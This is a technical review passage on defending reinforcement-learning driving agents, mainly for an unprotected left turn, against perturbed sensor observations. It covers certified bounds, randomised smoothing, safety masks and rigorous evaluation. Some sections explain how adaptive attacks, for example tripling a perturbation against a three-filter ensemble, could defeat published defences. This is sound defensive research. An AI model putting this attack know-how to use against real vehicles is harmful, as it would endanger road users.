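Wang and colleagues report that the trained cars remained robust under attack and drove well without one. These results do not carry over to a single left-turn agent that takes 26 numbers as input, because the cars in the study cooperate and steer from camera images.

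*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* (Lin, Nie and Hou, 2025) combines adversarial training with a curriculum for groups of cars with noisy sensors on a highway. A curriculum generally starts with easy conditions and makes them harder as the agents improve. It could also help a single left-turn agent. Without a curriculum, that agent might face attacks it cannot survive before it has learned to drive, and so learn never to enter the junction.

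### How much of the protection comes from driving slowly

CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s in clean driving, 15% less than the PPO agent's 12.97 m/s. A slower car is easier to protect because it stops sooner, within 7.9 m instead of 11.1 m under full braking at 7.6 m/s², and so has more time to correct a mistake once a true observation arrives. But it also takes 18% longer to cross the path of other traffic.

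In Wei and colleagues' results at ε = 0.05, agents that drove faster under attack generally collided more often. CARRL averaged 10.9 m/s and collided in 4% of episodes, SAC-Lag averaged 11.7 m/s and collided in 51%, and DARRL averaged 12.1 m/s and collided in 58%. The four agents that averaged more than 13 m/s collided in 77% to 87%. Speed may explain much of the difference in collision rates, but high speed is partly a result of successful attacks, because the attack sometimes makes a car accelerate.

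IGCARL is the best evidence that an agent can become more robust without slowing down much. Without attacks, it drove only 4% slower than PPO. Under attack at ε = 0.05, it averaged 12.8 m/s and collided in 13% of episodes, while SAC-Lag averaged 12.3 m/s and collided in 92% in the same test. IGCARL and CARRL were tested against different attacks in separate experiments, so it is unclear whether CARRL's extra caution makes it any safer than IGCARL.

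An agent that relies only on the current observation inevitably loses some speed. Like the agent with belief sets, it has to allow for the shortest true distance consistent with each reported distance, even when no one is attacking. If the adversary can add 10 m to the reported distance, the agent needs an extra 0.8 s in every gap ahead of a car approaching at 13 m/s.

Whether the slower driving is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much a crash matters. Under the left-turn reward, driving 2 m/s slower loses about 4 points over a full episode and a crash loses 12.3, so CARRL's slower driving raises the total reward only if it prevents a crash in at least one episode in three. It easily did so in training, but would not on a road where attacks are rare. A passenger would weigh speed against safety differently, since the slower speed adds only 1.4 s to every 100 m.

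A control experiment could separate the effect of caution from that of adversarial training. It would train ordinary PPO and SAC agents with a lower speed limit or a larger collision penalty until their clean speed matched CARRL's 11 m/s, then train a new adversary against each of them. If these agents also withstood most attacks, a speed limit would be an effective defence that takes much less computation than adversarial training.

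## Certified bounds and safety filters

A test against trained adversaries measures how often those adversaries succeed, but a stronger one may exist. A certificate covers every perturbation within a stated bound, including untested ones. Researchers can get this kind of guarantee either by proving how far a perturbation can change the policy's choices, or by checking each chosen action against a safety rule and overriding it if it fails. None of the studies below tested the left turn, so its figures here are again calculations.

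### Following a range of inputs through a network

Suppose a small network receives two numbers about a crossing car: its distance divided by 200 m (x₁) and its speed divided by 15 m/s (x₂). The network computes two hidden values and then an acceleration:

h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

a = h₁ − h₂

For a car 40 m away at 12 m/s, the inputs are 0.2 and 0.8. This gives h₁ = 0.2, h₂ = 0.4 and a = −0.2, so the agent brakes at 1.5 m/s².

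With ε = 0.05, x₁ can be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 and x₂ anything from 0.75 to 0.85. Interval propagation works out the lowest and highest possible value at each stage. h₁ lies between 0 and 0.45, and h₂ between 0.25 and 0.55. The action must therefore lie between 0 − 0.55 = −0.55 and 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, or anything from braking at 4.2 m/s² to accelerating at 1.5 m/s².

This range is correct but too wide. h₁ reaches 0.45 only when the reported distance is 50 m, and h₂ falls to 0.25 only when it is 30 m, so no single observation produces both. The true range is −0.375 to 0. No perturbation within the bound can make this agent accelerate, but interval propagation cannot prove it.

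A tighter method keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. The sum inside h₂ is always positive, so the "max" has no effect there. The sum z inside h₁ runs from −0.05 to 0.45, and over that range max(0, z) lies between the straight lines 0.9z and 0.9z + 0.045. Substituting the upper line gives

a ≤ 1.6x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 1.025

which is at most 0 within the bound. The lower line gives a ≥ −0.395, so this method comes close to the true range and proves that the agent won't accelerate.

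The straight lines used to bound each activation function fit less well as the perturbation size ε grows, and the approximation error accumulates from layer to layer, so the bounds are loosest for deep networks and large perturbations. Exact methods exist, but the verification problem is NP-complete, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

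Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add straight-line bounds to a DQN agent that has already finished training. For each action, their method computes Q_low(s′, a), a proved lower bound on the network's Q-value over all true states within ε of the received observation s′. The agent then takes the action with the highest bound:

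action = argmax_a Q_low(s′, a)

The method, called CARRL, is unrelated to the left-turn agent of the same name. Sun and Zheng's belief-set agent follows a similar worst-case rule but has no proved bounds.

The method also limits how much value the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. Suppose the bounds put the value of accelerating between 4 and 20, and the value of braking between 12 and 15. The agent brakes, which in the true state is at most 20 − 12 = 8 worse than the best action.

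This certificate concerns predicted return and assumes that the network's Q-values are correct. If they can be wrong by up to α, the possible loss grows by 2α. The Q-values also come from training without attacks, so they predict the return assuming that all later observations are accurate. An adversary that keeps attacking can cause further losses at every step. Everett and colleagues leave adversaries that plan several steps ahead to future work.

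In the test, a simulated robot moved at 1 m/s past another moving agent and chose among 11 changes of heading. The adversary could falsify the other agent's position by up to 0.23 m. Collisions became rarer as the defence assumed larger position errors. The robot's return rose at first, but fell sharply once the assumed error exceeded about 0.2 m. In one scenario with an assumed error of 2 m, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

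Loose bounds explain part of this caution. In one example with a large assumed error, the lowest Q-value found by sampling was 0.30, while the proved bound was 0.16. But when the assumed error was below 0.1 m, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as the faster one over 99% of the time. The faster method took 1.85 ms per decision, compared with 0.30 ms for the plain network, so computing time is not an obstacle for a network this small.

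The left turn would probably require more caution than this. An error of 0.2 m at 1 m/s corresponds to 0.2 s of travel, compared with 0.8 s for an error of 10 m at 13 m/s. The left-turn agent also outputs a continuous acceleration, so it would first have to be changed to choose from a fixed list.

### Training on the bounds

Ordinary training does not optimize for tight bounds. RADIAL-RL (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2020) includes the bounds in the training objective. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as computing an upper bound on the training loss over all perturbations within ε, then adjusting the network to lower that bound. In the *CROP* experiments, ε rose gradually from 0 to 1/255 during training.

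Adversarial training lowers the loss for the perturbation the adversary found, which may not be the worst one. In the small network above, training on interval bounds would instead lower the upper limit of 0.20 until the bound ruled out acceleration. The trained network still needs a certificate for each new observation, because a low average bound in training does not guarantee a low bound for every observation.

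### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, avoids the problem of depth because it needs only the network's outputs. CROP applies it to agents that choose from a list of actions. It makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, averages the Q-values for each action across the copies, and takes the action with the highest average. These averages change only slowly as the observation changes, even if the network's own outputs change sharply.

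Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The chosen action then stays the same for every perturbation with a total length of up to

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length r is called the certified radius. If σ is 0.1, q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.5, then r = 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.042.

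In the left turn, with distances divided by 200 m, this radius would cover an error of 8.4 m in one distance if all other entries were correct. If the adversary changed all 26 entries equally, it would cover only about 1.7 m in each distance. Changing every entry by 0.05 gives a perturbation of length 0.25. Certifying a radius that large with the same two averages would take a σ of about 0.6, or noise of 120 m in every distance. An agent could hardly tell near cars from far ones through that much noise, so its averages for different actions would move closer together and the radius would shrink again.

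The guarantee applies to the smoothed agent, so the car has to average over noisy copies of its observation at every step. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies per observation, which took their computers 2 to 9 seconds. A car at 13 m/s travels at least 26 m in that time. A network that reads 26 numbers should be much faster than their largest ones, which process images. Using fewer copies would also save time, but it would increase the sampling error that the certificate has to allow for in each average, from about 1.2% of the value range with 10,000 copies to 12% with 100. If the averages for two actions differ by less than twice this error, the choice between them can't be certified.

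The largest radii in the study come from the Atari game Freeway. An agent trained with RADIAL-RL reached 1.6, and agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' consistency penalties exceeded 2. These radii are total lengths over a whole image. Spread evenly over the 100,800 colour values that the paper gives for each image, a length of 1.6 changes each value by only about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels.

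CROP's only driving test used highway-env. Everett and colleagues' method did best when there was little noise, and RADIAL-RL had the best guaranteed returns when the noise was strong. One of the agents trained with a consistency penalty kept its choice of action stable over the widest range of noise. The paper plots the certified radii without converting them to metres or m/s, so its ranking of methods is more useful to a car designer than the radii are.

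### Guarantees for a whole episode

CROP also offers lower bounds on the return of an episode. For one of them, the program drives 10,000 episodes with random noise in every observation and sorts them by return. If an adversary then adds a perturbation of length ℓ at each of H steps, the median return is at least the return found at the percentile

p = Φ(−ℓ · √H / σ)

of the noisy episodes. For the left turn, with ℓ = 0.25, 30 steps and σ = 0.5, this is the 0.3rd percentile. If more than 0.3% of the noisy drives end with the low return of a crash, the certificate guarantees no more than that low return. If the adversary can attack only five steps, the same calculation gives the 13th percentile, so a small attack budget makes certification much easier. But a σ of 0.5 still means noise of 100 m in every distance.

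A more serious weakness of this bound is that its proof assumes the perturbations do not depend on what happens during the episode. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound fails against an adversary that reacts, and all the learned adversaries in the left turn react to the traffic. Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) covers such adversaries. According to Wu and colleagues, it certifies whether the return stays above a chosen threshold when the total size of all perturbations in an episode is limited.

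For adversaries that react to the agent, CROP computes a bound by search. It uses the certified radii to find which actions a perturbation of a given size could cause at each step, then tries all of them in the simulator. The lowest return it finds is the bound. The search covers one starting situation at a time and requires that the same actions always have the same outcome. It is also slow, because if two actions are possible at each of 30 steps, there are over a billion possible episodes. Some searches took four to five days, and those in highway-env covered only 10 steps.

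Sampling errors add up too. The researchers certified each state with 95% confidence, so if the search depends on 30 independently sampled states, confidence in the final bound falls to 21%. A stricter confidence level for each state would fix this and raise the sampling error only from 1.2% to 1.8% of the value range.

Where the search is feasible, its bounds can be tight. In Freeway, the guaranteed return often equalled the return under a PGD attack. In highway-env, the two returns differed clearly for RADIAL-RL and for Everett and colleagues' method when the noise was strong. Either the attack was too weak or the bound was too low, and the experiment cannot show which.

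### Why a stable action can still lead to a crash

Suppose a certificate guarantees that an attack can change the left-turn agent's acceleration by at most 1 m/s². An adversary that sustains the maximum change for 3 s moves the car ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 m from where it would have been, about the length of a car, and changes its speed by 3 m/s. Whether this causes a collision depends on how much room the unattacked car would have left, which the certificate doesn't cover.

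A proof that the action does not change at all is stronger. If it holds at every step of an episode, the attacked drive is identical to the clean one, but both may still end in a crash. A TD3 agent that crashes in a fifth of its clean episodes would crash just as often under attack, even if every action were certified.

A guaranteed return does not rule out a collision either. Under the left-turn reward, a car that drives at top speed and crashes at step 20 collects 19 points, while one that averages 9 m/s for all 30 steps without crashing collects 18. However, certification can use a different reward from training. If an episode scores 1 when there is no collision and 0 otherwise, a bound on the average return is also a bound on the collision rate. This bound would hold only for traffic that behaves like the simulated traffic.

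### Checking the action against a safety rule

A safety filter aims at collisions directly. It leaves the policy as it is and checks each action before the car carries it out. For a car ahead in the same lane, a simple filter requires a minimum distance of

d_min = v·τ + v²/2b − v_f²/2b

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, v_f the speed of the car ahead, τ the delay before the ego vehicle brakes, and b the braking rate of both cars. If the ego vehicle drives at 13 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7.6 m/s², it needs 6.5 + 11.1 − 6.6 = 11 m. When an action would leave less than this, the filter makes the car brake instead.

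The car starts at a safe distance, and the filter allows only actions after which the car could still stop behind the one ahead, so it never hits that car, whatever the policy does. This guarantee requires that the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed, that the filter has correct distances and speeds, and that braking is always safe. Braking is not always safe in the middle of a junction, so a filter for the left turn has to check before the car enters that there is time to clear the whole crossing.

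If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the filter can be a mask that sets the probability of each dangerous action to zero before the agent chooses. The mask can also operate during training, so the agent wastes less time on actions that lead to crashes.

### A masked agent in highway traffic

*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2023) combines a mask with adversarial training. Its agent, RRL-SG, drives on a motorway in SUMO. The agent observes 15 numbers, mostly about the six nearest vehicles, and can accelerate, brake, keep its speed or change lanes in either direction. During training, an adversary perturbed both the agent's observations and the traffic dynamics.

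The mask takes its minimum distance, d_min, from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules proposed by Intel. The formula resembles the one above but lets braking build up gradually. If the car ahead is too close, the mask blocks acceleration, and if the car behind is too close, it blocks braking. Lane changes require a larger distance, d_min multiplied by a constant.

The table shows the average number of collisions, apparently per ten episodes, since no value exceeds 10. D3QN is a variant of DQN, and OARL is the robust agent from the earlier lane-changing experiment, which uses adversarial training but no mask.

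| Agent | Normal traffic, no attack | Normal traffic, attack | Heavy traffic, no attack | Heavy traffic, attack | Speed in heavy traffic under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 1.02 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 6.24 | 10.1 m/s |
| PPO | 1.32 | 9.02 | 4.24 | 9.92 | 8.0 m/s |
| SAC | 0.28 | 4.14 | 0.72 | 6.42 | 10.0 m/s |
| OARL | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 1.58 | 32.0 m/s |
| RRL-SG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.6 m/s |

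RRL-SG had no collisions in light traffic either, and it drove only 4% slower than OARL in heavy traffic under attack. It also completed every merge from a slip road without further training. If the researchers ran 100 episodes for each of the five trained agents, zero collisions in 500 episodes is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.6%.

The mask probably made the difference, because OARL also changed its choices very little under attack and still crashed. But He and colleagues did not test their agent without the mask, or an ordinary agent with it, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

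No collisions occurred in the tests, but the mask's rules do not guarantee this. The mask never blocks keeping the current speed, so an agent can keep closing in on a slower car. If another car follows closely behind, the mask forbids braking. The agent can brake only at 2 m/s², which takes 225 m to stop a car from 30 m/s. He et al. describe the mask as guaranteeing collision safety, but they leave theoretical guarantees for future work.

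They also tested the trained agents on a small real vehicle in an empty 8 m by 8 m laboratory space. All five RRL-SG agents kept driving straight under attack, while one of the five OARL agents turned. With no other vehicles present, the mask had nothing to block, so this test evaluated only the policy.

### A filter needs a margin or its own sensor

The paper does not make clear whether the mask read the true or the perturbed observation during the attacks. This matters because a filter that reads manipulated data inherits the error. For example, if the car ahead is 8 m away but the observation puts it at 18 m, the filter that requires 11 m would detect no violation. The adversary in the Nanyang tests was designed to change the policy's choice, not to mislead the mask, so even a mask that read perturbed data may not have been tested against its worst case.

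The filter can allow for the error by adding a margin to the minimum distance. If the adversary can add up to 10 m to a reported distance, the filter has to require 11 + 10 = 21 m, and it then rejects the false 18 m. Under ε = 0.05, the adversary can also overstate the speed of the car ahead by 0.75 m/s, which requires about one more metre of margin. Multiplying the minimum distance by a factor, as the Nanyang mask does for lane changes, fails when that distance is small. Behind a faster car it can be zero, and multiplying then adds no margin.

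In the left turn, a margin of 10 m adds 0.8 s to the gap the car needs. If the car takes 3 s to clear the junction and crossing cars arrive at random, one every two seconds on average, the share of gaps that are long enough falls from 22% to 15%. With larger errors or denser traffic, the car might not find a long enough gap within a 30-step episode.

A second, independent sensor allows a much smaller margin. Cars often carry several sensors for redundancy, and Demontis and colleagues give typical ranges of up to 200 m for lidar, about the same for radar, and up to 100 m for cameras. A car driving at 13 m/s takes 7.7 s to cover 100 m, so any of these sensors would detect it in time, but ultrasonic parking sensors would not. If the filter uses the shorter of the two reported distances and the second sensor is accurate to 1 m, the filter needs a margin of 1 m instead of 10 m, and the car waits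 less than 0.1 s longer for a gap.

The second sensor would also reveal a car that the adversary had deleted from the observation, which no margin can do. But its data must reach the filter by a separate route. If both sensors feed the same perception software and the adversary controls it, the filter receives the same false distance from both.

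## Testing whether a defence works

A low collision rate under attack can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Research on image classifiers has often confused the two. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist of the common errors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already passed tests with attacks tailored to them. Most of the rules in these two papers also apply to driving agents, and the published left-turn experiments violate several of them.

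### Attack the whole defended system

Testing a defence with attacks that ignore it shows only that it stops such attacks. Carlini and colleagues call such a test a bare minimum and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence. The attacker should know everything about the defence except small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as freshly drawn random numbers.

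Against a detector, the adversary has to change the agent's action without raising an alarm. Adding the detector's score to the quantity the attack minimises can make the attack choose a weaker perturbation even when a stronger one would also go undetected. Suppose the target is full acceleration (a\* = 1), the alarm goes off above a score of 0.5, and the attack minimises J + 2 × score, where J is the squared distance to the target action. Perturbation A moves the action to 0.6 with a score of 0.45. Perturbation B moves it to 0.1 with a score of 0.05. Neither raises an alarm and A is far more dangerous, but the sum is 1.06 for A and 0.91 for B, so the attack picks B. Penalising only the part of the score above 0.5 fixes this. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the thirteen evaluations.

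To attack a policy protected by a purifier, the attacker needs the gradient through both the purifier and the policy. Rounding blocks this gradient, so the standard attack computes the action with the rounding in place but computes the gradient as if the rounding had returned its input unchanged. A diffusion purifier adds fresh random noise on each run, which changes the gradient, so the attack should average the gradient over many runs. Averaging over 25 runs reduces the random part to a fifth of its size in a single run.

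An adversarially trained agent has no extra component to attack, and it has already learned to resist the adversary it trained with. The adaptive attack is therefore to train a new adversary from scratch against the finished agent. The papers on IGCARL and CARRL, the two left-turn agents with adversarial training, do not state whether their test adversaries were new. In both papers, training and testing use the same kind of adversary and the same 50 small gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness.

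Xiong and colleagues applied these rules in reinforcement learning by including their denoiser in the policy that the attack differentiates, adding a term for the detector, and, for one type of attack, training an adversary against the defended agent. In more than half of their comparisons, these attacks did less harm than attacks that ignored the defence. On Carlini and colleagues' checklist, that is a sign that the adaptive attack needs more work.

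Until someone finds a better attack, the evaluator can run every attack on the same traffic and count an episode as lost if any of them causes a crash. If two attacks each cause crashes in 40 of 100 episodes, and 20 of those episodes are the same for both, 60 episodes count as lost. This overstates what one attacker could do, since nobody can try two attacks on the same real traffic, but it is the safer figure for a defender to use.

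### Check that a larger ε does more harm

Every perturbation within ε = 0.03 is also within ε = 0.05, so the best possible adversary can't do less harm at 0.05 than at 0.03. If a test shows less harm at 0.05, the attack was too weak or the two results came from different agents.

In the results of Fan and colleagues, IGCARL's success rate rose from 74.5% at ε = 0.03 to 87.2% at 0.05, and that of the rival agent DARRL rose from 57.3% to 68.2%. DARRL's training runs differed so much at 0.03 that its rise could be chance, but IGCARL's could not. There are at least three possible explanations:

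- The test adversary may have been weak at 0.05. It did crash the undefended PPO agent slightly more often there (99.0% against 96.5%), so it worked in general. But a robust agent gives an adversary few collisions to learn from, and it may have learned little.
- The agents may hide their gradients. If the action hardly changes close to the clean observation, the gradient gives no useful direction, although a dangerous perturbation may exist further away.
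- The figures may come from separately trained agents. The paper lists all three values of ε among its training settings. An agent trained at 0.05 could do better in its own test than another agent trained at 0.03 did.

To tell these explanations apart, one could freeze the network of the agent tested at 0.05 and attack it in three ways. The first attack reuses the adversary from the test at 0.03 and keeps its perturbations within 0.03. The second trains a new adversary at 0.05, and the third estimates gradients from queries. If the reused adversary again causes collisions in about 25% of episodes, the published 12.8% was too low, because perturbations within 0.03 are also within the 0.05 limit. If the query-based attack causes more collisions than the gradient-based one, the agent's gradients are masked. If none of the three attacks raises the collision rate much above 12.8%, the two published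 figures probably describe different agents.

The paper doesn't report how many training runs it used, but the averages in its table suggest five at ε = 0.01 and three at ε = 0.05. A success rate measured on 200 episodes is a multiple of 0.5%, so an average over five runs is a multiple of 0.1%. Averages at 0.01, such as 41.3%, fit that pattern. The averages of 87.17% and 68.17% at 0.05 can't come from five runs, but they fit three. If two of the five runs are missing at 0.05, their absence alone could have raised the average.

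The same check works for the attack budget, since an adversary allowed more attacks should do at least as well. In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues found that in heavy traffic a sparse FGSM attack of about three steps crashed the PPO agent in 92% of episodes, while the continuous FGSM attack crashed it in only 74%. With PGD the continuous attack reached 100%, so FGSM's tendency to overshoot probably explains the lower figure. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack in any evaluation.

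They also recommend raising ε until the attack always succeeds. If the program divides distances by 200 m, ε = 0.5 allows errors of up to 100 m. If an agent still turns safely under such errors, either it has stopped using its observations or the attack is broken. The IGCARL tests end at ε = 0.05, where the measured risk was still falling.

### Add random noise and direct control as reference points

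Random noise within the same bound sets a minimum for the harm an attack should do. If an attack does no more harm than noise, it has failed, and the result is weak evidence of how well the defence works. The table shows how much this matters, using average returns for two simulated walking robots from tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial decision process. SA-PPO is PPO with their consistency penalty. The "largest change" attack searches for the perturbation that changes the action most. The strongest attacks in these tests used a separately trained value function to find harmful actions.

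| Robot (ε) | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Largest change | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Hopper (0.075) | SA-PPO | 3,523 | 3,080 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | SA-PPO | 4,912 | 4,895 | 4,756 | 2,468 |

In Walker2d, the "largest change" attack harmed the undefended PPO agent no more than noise did. An evaluator who stopped after this attack would have concluded that the agent keeps 97% of its return under attack, when the true figure is at most 20%.

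The left-turn studies do not report how often agents collide under random noise of a size comparable to the attack's perturbations. Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL with noise vectors only about a fifth as long as the perturbations their attack can produce, and did not count collisions. The "random attack" in *Less is More* randomises only the target actions, not the perturbations.

The upper reference point is an adversary that sets the agent's action directly. No defence of the observations can stop it, so it shows how many crashes the traffic allows. The damage from an attack on observations can then be expressed as a share of what was possible:

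share = (attack − clean) / (direct control − clean)

In light traffic, the FNI-RL agent in *Less is More* collided in 2% of clean episodes, 64% under the sparse FGSM attack and 70% under direct control. The attack therefore raised the collision rate by 62 percentage points, which is 91% of the 68-point increase under direct control. The direct-control rate can underestimate the possible damage because it also comes from a trained adversary. Against the PPO agent in light traffic, the collision rate was 84% under the sparse PGD attack and only 78% under direct control, though with 100 episodes that difference could be chance.

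### Count episodes and training runs separately

If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 episodes, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 6 percentage points either way. Running four times as many episodes would halve that margin. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 85% one takes about 700 episodes per agent.

This formula fails when there are no collisions, because it gives a margin of zero. The highest true collision rate p compatible with n collision-free episodes solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. A true rate of 1.5% is therefore compatible with 200 collision-free episodes. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a collision.

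*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* ranks defences in the game Pong by their average return over ten episodes. A ranking based on so few episodes is reliable only when the differences between defences are very large. In the left-turn task, for example, nine successes in ten episodes would be compatible with any true success rate from about 60% to 98%.

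Running more test episodes does not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. At ε = 0.03, DARRL's success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs, while chance variation over 200 episodes would produce only about 3.5. If DARRL's average of 57.3% covers four runs, as the decimals in that row suggest, its margin of error is 37 points either way. IGCARL's 74.5% is well within that margin, so its advantage at ε = 0.03 is not established. At ε = 0.05, both agents' results vary little between runs, and IGCARL's 19-point advantage has a margin of error of only about 5 points.

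Too little variation between runs is also a warning sign. At ε = 0.07, Wei and colleagues report a success rate of 61.33% for CARRL with a standard deviation of 0.29 points, and they describe five training runs with 500 test episodes each. Even with five identical agents, the success rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points if the test episodes were independent. The PPO agent's standard deviation at the same ε is exactly zero. The tests probably reused the same traffic with agents that behaved almost identically, or tested one agent several times, though Wei and colleagues take the low variation as evidence that CARRL's robustness is systematic.

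CARRL's average of 61.33% does not fit the description either, because an average over five runs of 500 episodes must be a multiple of 0.04%. It does fit three runs of 200 episodes, as do nearly all the averages in that table. If those runs repeated the same episodes, only 200 were distinct, and the margin of error on CARRL's average is almost 7 points.

### Compare the same baseline across papers

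When not under attack, DARRL completed 98.5% of its left turns in the tests by Fan and colleagues but only 81.7% in those by Wei and colleagues, although several researchers worked on both papers. Both papers used the same traffic density, speed limit and acceleration limits, but they differ in the training batch size (128 and 64) and in how they describe the surrounding drivers. Wei and colleagues also don't say how long they trained their agent. A gap this large suggests that at least one of the DARRL agents is a poor copy of the original.

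When a baseline is poorly trained, the ranking of agents can depend on whether they are compared by collision rate under attack or by the increase over clean episodes. In Wei and colleagues' test at ε = 0.05, DARRL collided in 57.8% of attacked episodes and SAC-Lag, which had no adversarial training, in 50.5%. But DARRL also collided in 18.3% of clean episodes, compared with 3.7% for SAC-Lag. The attack added 39.5 percentage points for DARRL and 46.8 for SAC-Lag, so DARRL resisted it better when measured by the increase.

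An evaluator should therefore reproduce a baseline's published clean result before attacking it or, better still, test the network that its designers trained. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and trained models for this reason. They mention an earlier review in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Wei and colleagues discuss IGCARL but did not test it, so the comparison that would matter most for CARRL is missing.

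The weakest attack also belongs in the table. At ε = 0.01, plain SAC scored 99.2% and IGCARL 96.0%. The gap is within IGCARL's margin of about 5 points, so SAC may not be better, but IGCARL shows no benefit against errors this small. The CARRL tests start at ε = 0.03, so they can't show whether CARRL helps at 0.01.

### Report speed and clean driving with every figure

In Fan and colleagues' IGCARL tests at ε = 0.03, the TD3 and DARRL agents had similar collision rates, at 45% and 43% of episodes. But TD3 completed only 3% of its turns, compared with 57% for DARRL. The TD3 agent had slowed to 8.2 m/s, and in about half of its episodes it neither crashed nor completed the turn.

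A small loss under attack can also mean that the agent already performed badly without one. In Walker2d, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a PPO agent that had trained under attack about half of the time. Its return fell only from −11 without an attack to −11.6 under the strongest one, but it had apparently never learned to walk, since ordinary PPO earned 4,620 in the same task.

Reporting a detector's false alarms at a single threshold is not enough, because the designer can choose the threshold that looks best. A curve of detected attacks against false alarms shows the trade-off at every threshold.

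### Change the traffic, the task and the attack

An agent may have learned to handle only one traffic density, junction or adversary. Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL at two further densities, reported as 0.03 and 0.07 vehicles per second. These are probably misprints for 0.3 and 0.7, the values in the group's other papers. At 0.07, a new vehicle would appear only every 14 seconds, so there would rarely be a car to hit, yet FNI-RL's success rate fell below 10% at the density reported as 0.07. Because density changes the number of possible crashes, each density needs its own clean and direct-control figures.

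Neither IGCARL nor CARRL has results for a second manoeuvre. Merging would be a natural one to test because the same group has already built attacks for it.

A test should include different kinds of attack. BIM and PGD are so similar that using both adds little. It would be more informative to combine a few well-timed perturbations, constant perturbations, delayed data and invented scenes like those of SHIFT. The last two can exceed the perturbation limit ε that a defence was designed for. Failing against them does not disprove a claim that the defence works within ε, but a buyer of the car would still want to know about the failure.

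### Three filters against one simple attack

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Its DQN agent drives in highway-env, observes 25 numbers and chooses among five actions. Three filters process each observation separately. One adds a little random noise, one is an autoencoder trained on 5,000 clean observations, and one uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main patterns. The agent acts on the average of the three results.

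| Collision rate | Highway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 3% | 1% |
| FGSM attack, no filter | 50% | 69% |
| FGSM attack, one filter | 24–26% | 39% |
| FGSM attack, all three filters | 9% | 2% |

The improvement from one filter to three is too large to be chance with 100 episodes per setting. But the attack was not adaptive, because the published algorithm computes the gradient for the policy alone and adds the perturbation before the filters. The study used only FGSM, did not state ε, and left stronger attacks to future work. Noise cannot remove a perturbation, yet the noise filter alone halved the highway collisions, so the attack was probably only just strong enough to change the agent's choice.

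An attacker who knows about the filters could do much better. The noise filter lets the whole perturbation through, so a third of it reaches the agent even if the other two filters remove it completely. Tripling the perturbation would then restore its full effect. If the perturbation also follows the patterns that the PCA filter keeps, at least two thirds of it reaches the agent. The attacker could find such a perturbation by computing the ordinary gradient through all three filters and averaging it over the noise.

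The study also has no test of the filtered agent without an attack. On the highway, the filtered agent earned an average reward of 18.4 under attack, compared with 30.6 for the unfiltered agent without an attack. A collision rate of 9% is too low to explain most of that drop. Mohan and colleagues attribute it to the continuing attack, but the filters may distort the observations enough to make the agent drive worse.

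### A reporting template

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper from outside reinforcement learning, answers Carlini and colleagues' checklist item by item, which makes gaps easy to find. Under "threat model", it lists features of the defence, such as the absence of a detector, but omits the attacker's goal and permitted actions. A template with fields for specific numbers and settings is harder to fill in vaguely. The one below contains the CARRL result at ε = 0.05 from Wei and colleagues. The most important missing entry is a test with a new adversary, because every other figure for attacked driving depends on how strong the adversary was.

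| What to report | CARRL at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Task | Unprotected left turn in SUMO, 0.5 new vehicles per second, at most 30 steps |
| What the attacker knows | The agent's network, the clean observation and the agent's clean action |
| What the attacker may change | All 26 entries, in at most five steps |
| ε in physical units | Not stated; 10 m and 0.75 m/s if the program divides by 200 m and 15 m/s |
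| Attack method | PPO adversary, BIM with 50 iterations of ε/50 |
| New adversary against the finished agent | Not stated |
| Attack without gradients | Not reported |
| Clean driving | 100% success, 0% collisions, 10.98 m/s |
| Driving under attack | 95.6% success, 4.4% collisions, 10.91 m/s |
| Undefended SAC agent, same attack | 12.8% success, 87.0% collisions, 13.17 m/s |
| Random noise within the same ε | Not reported |
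| Direct control of the action | Not reported |
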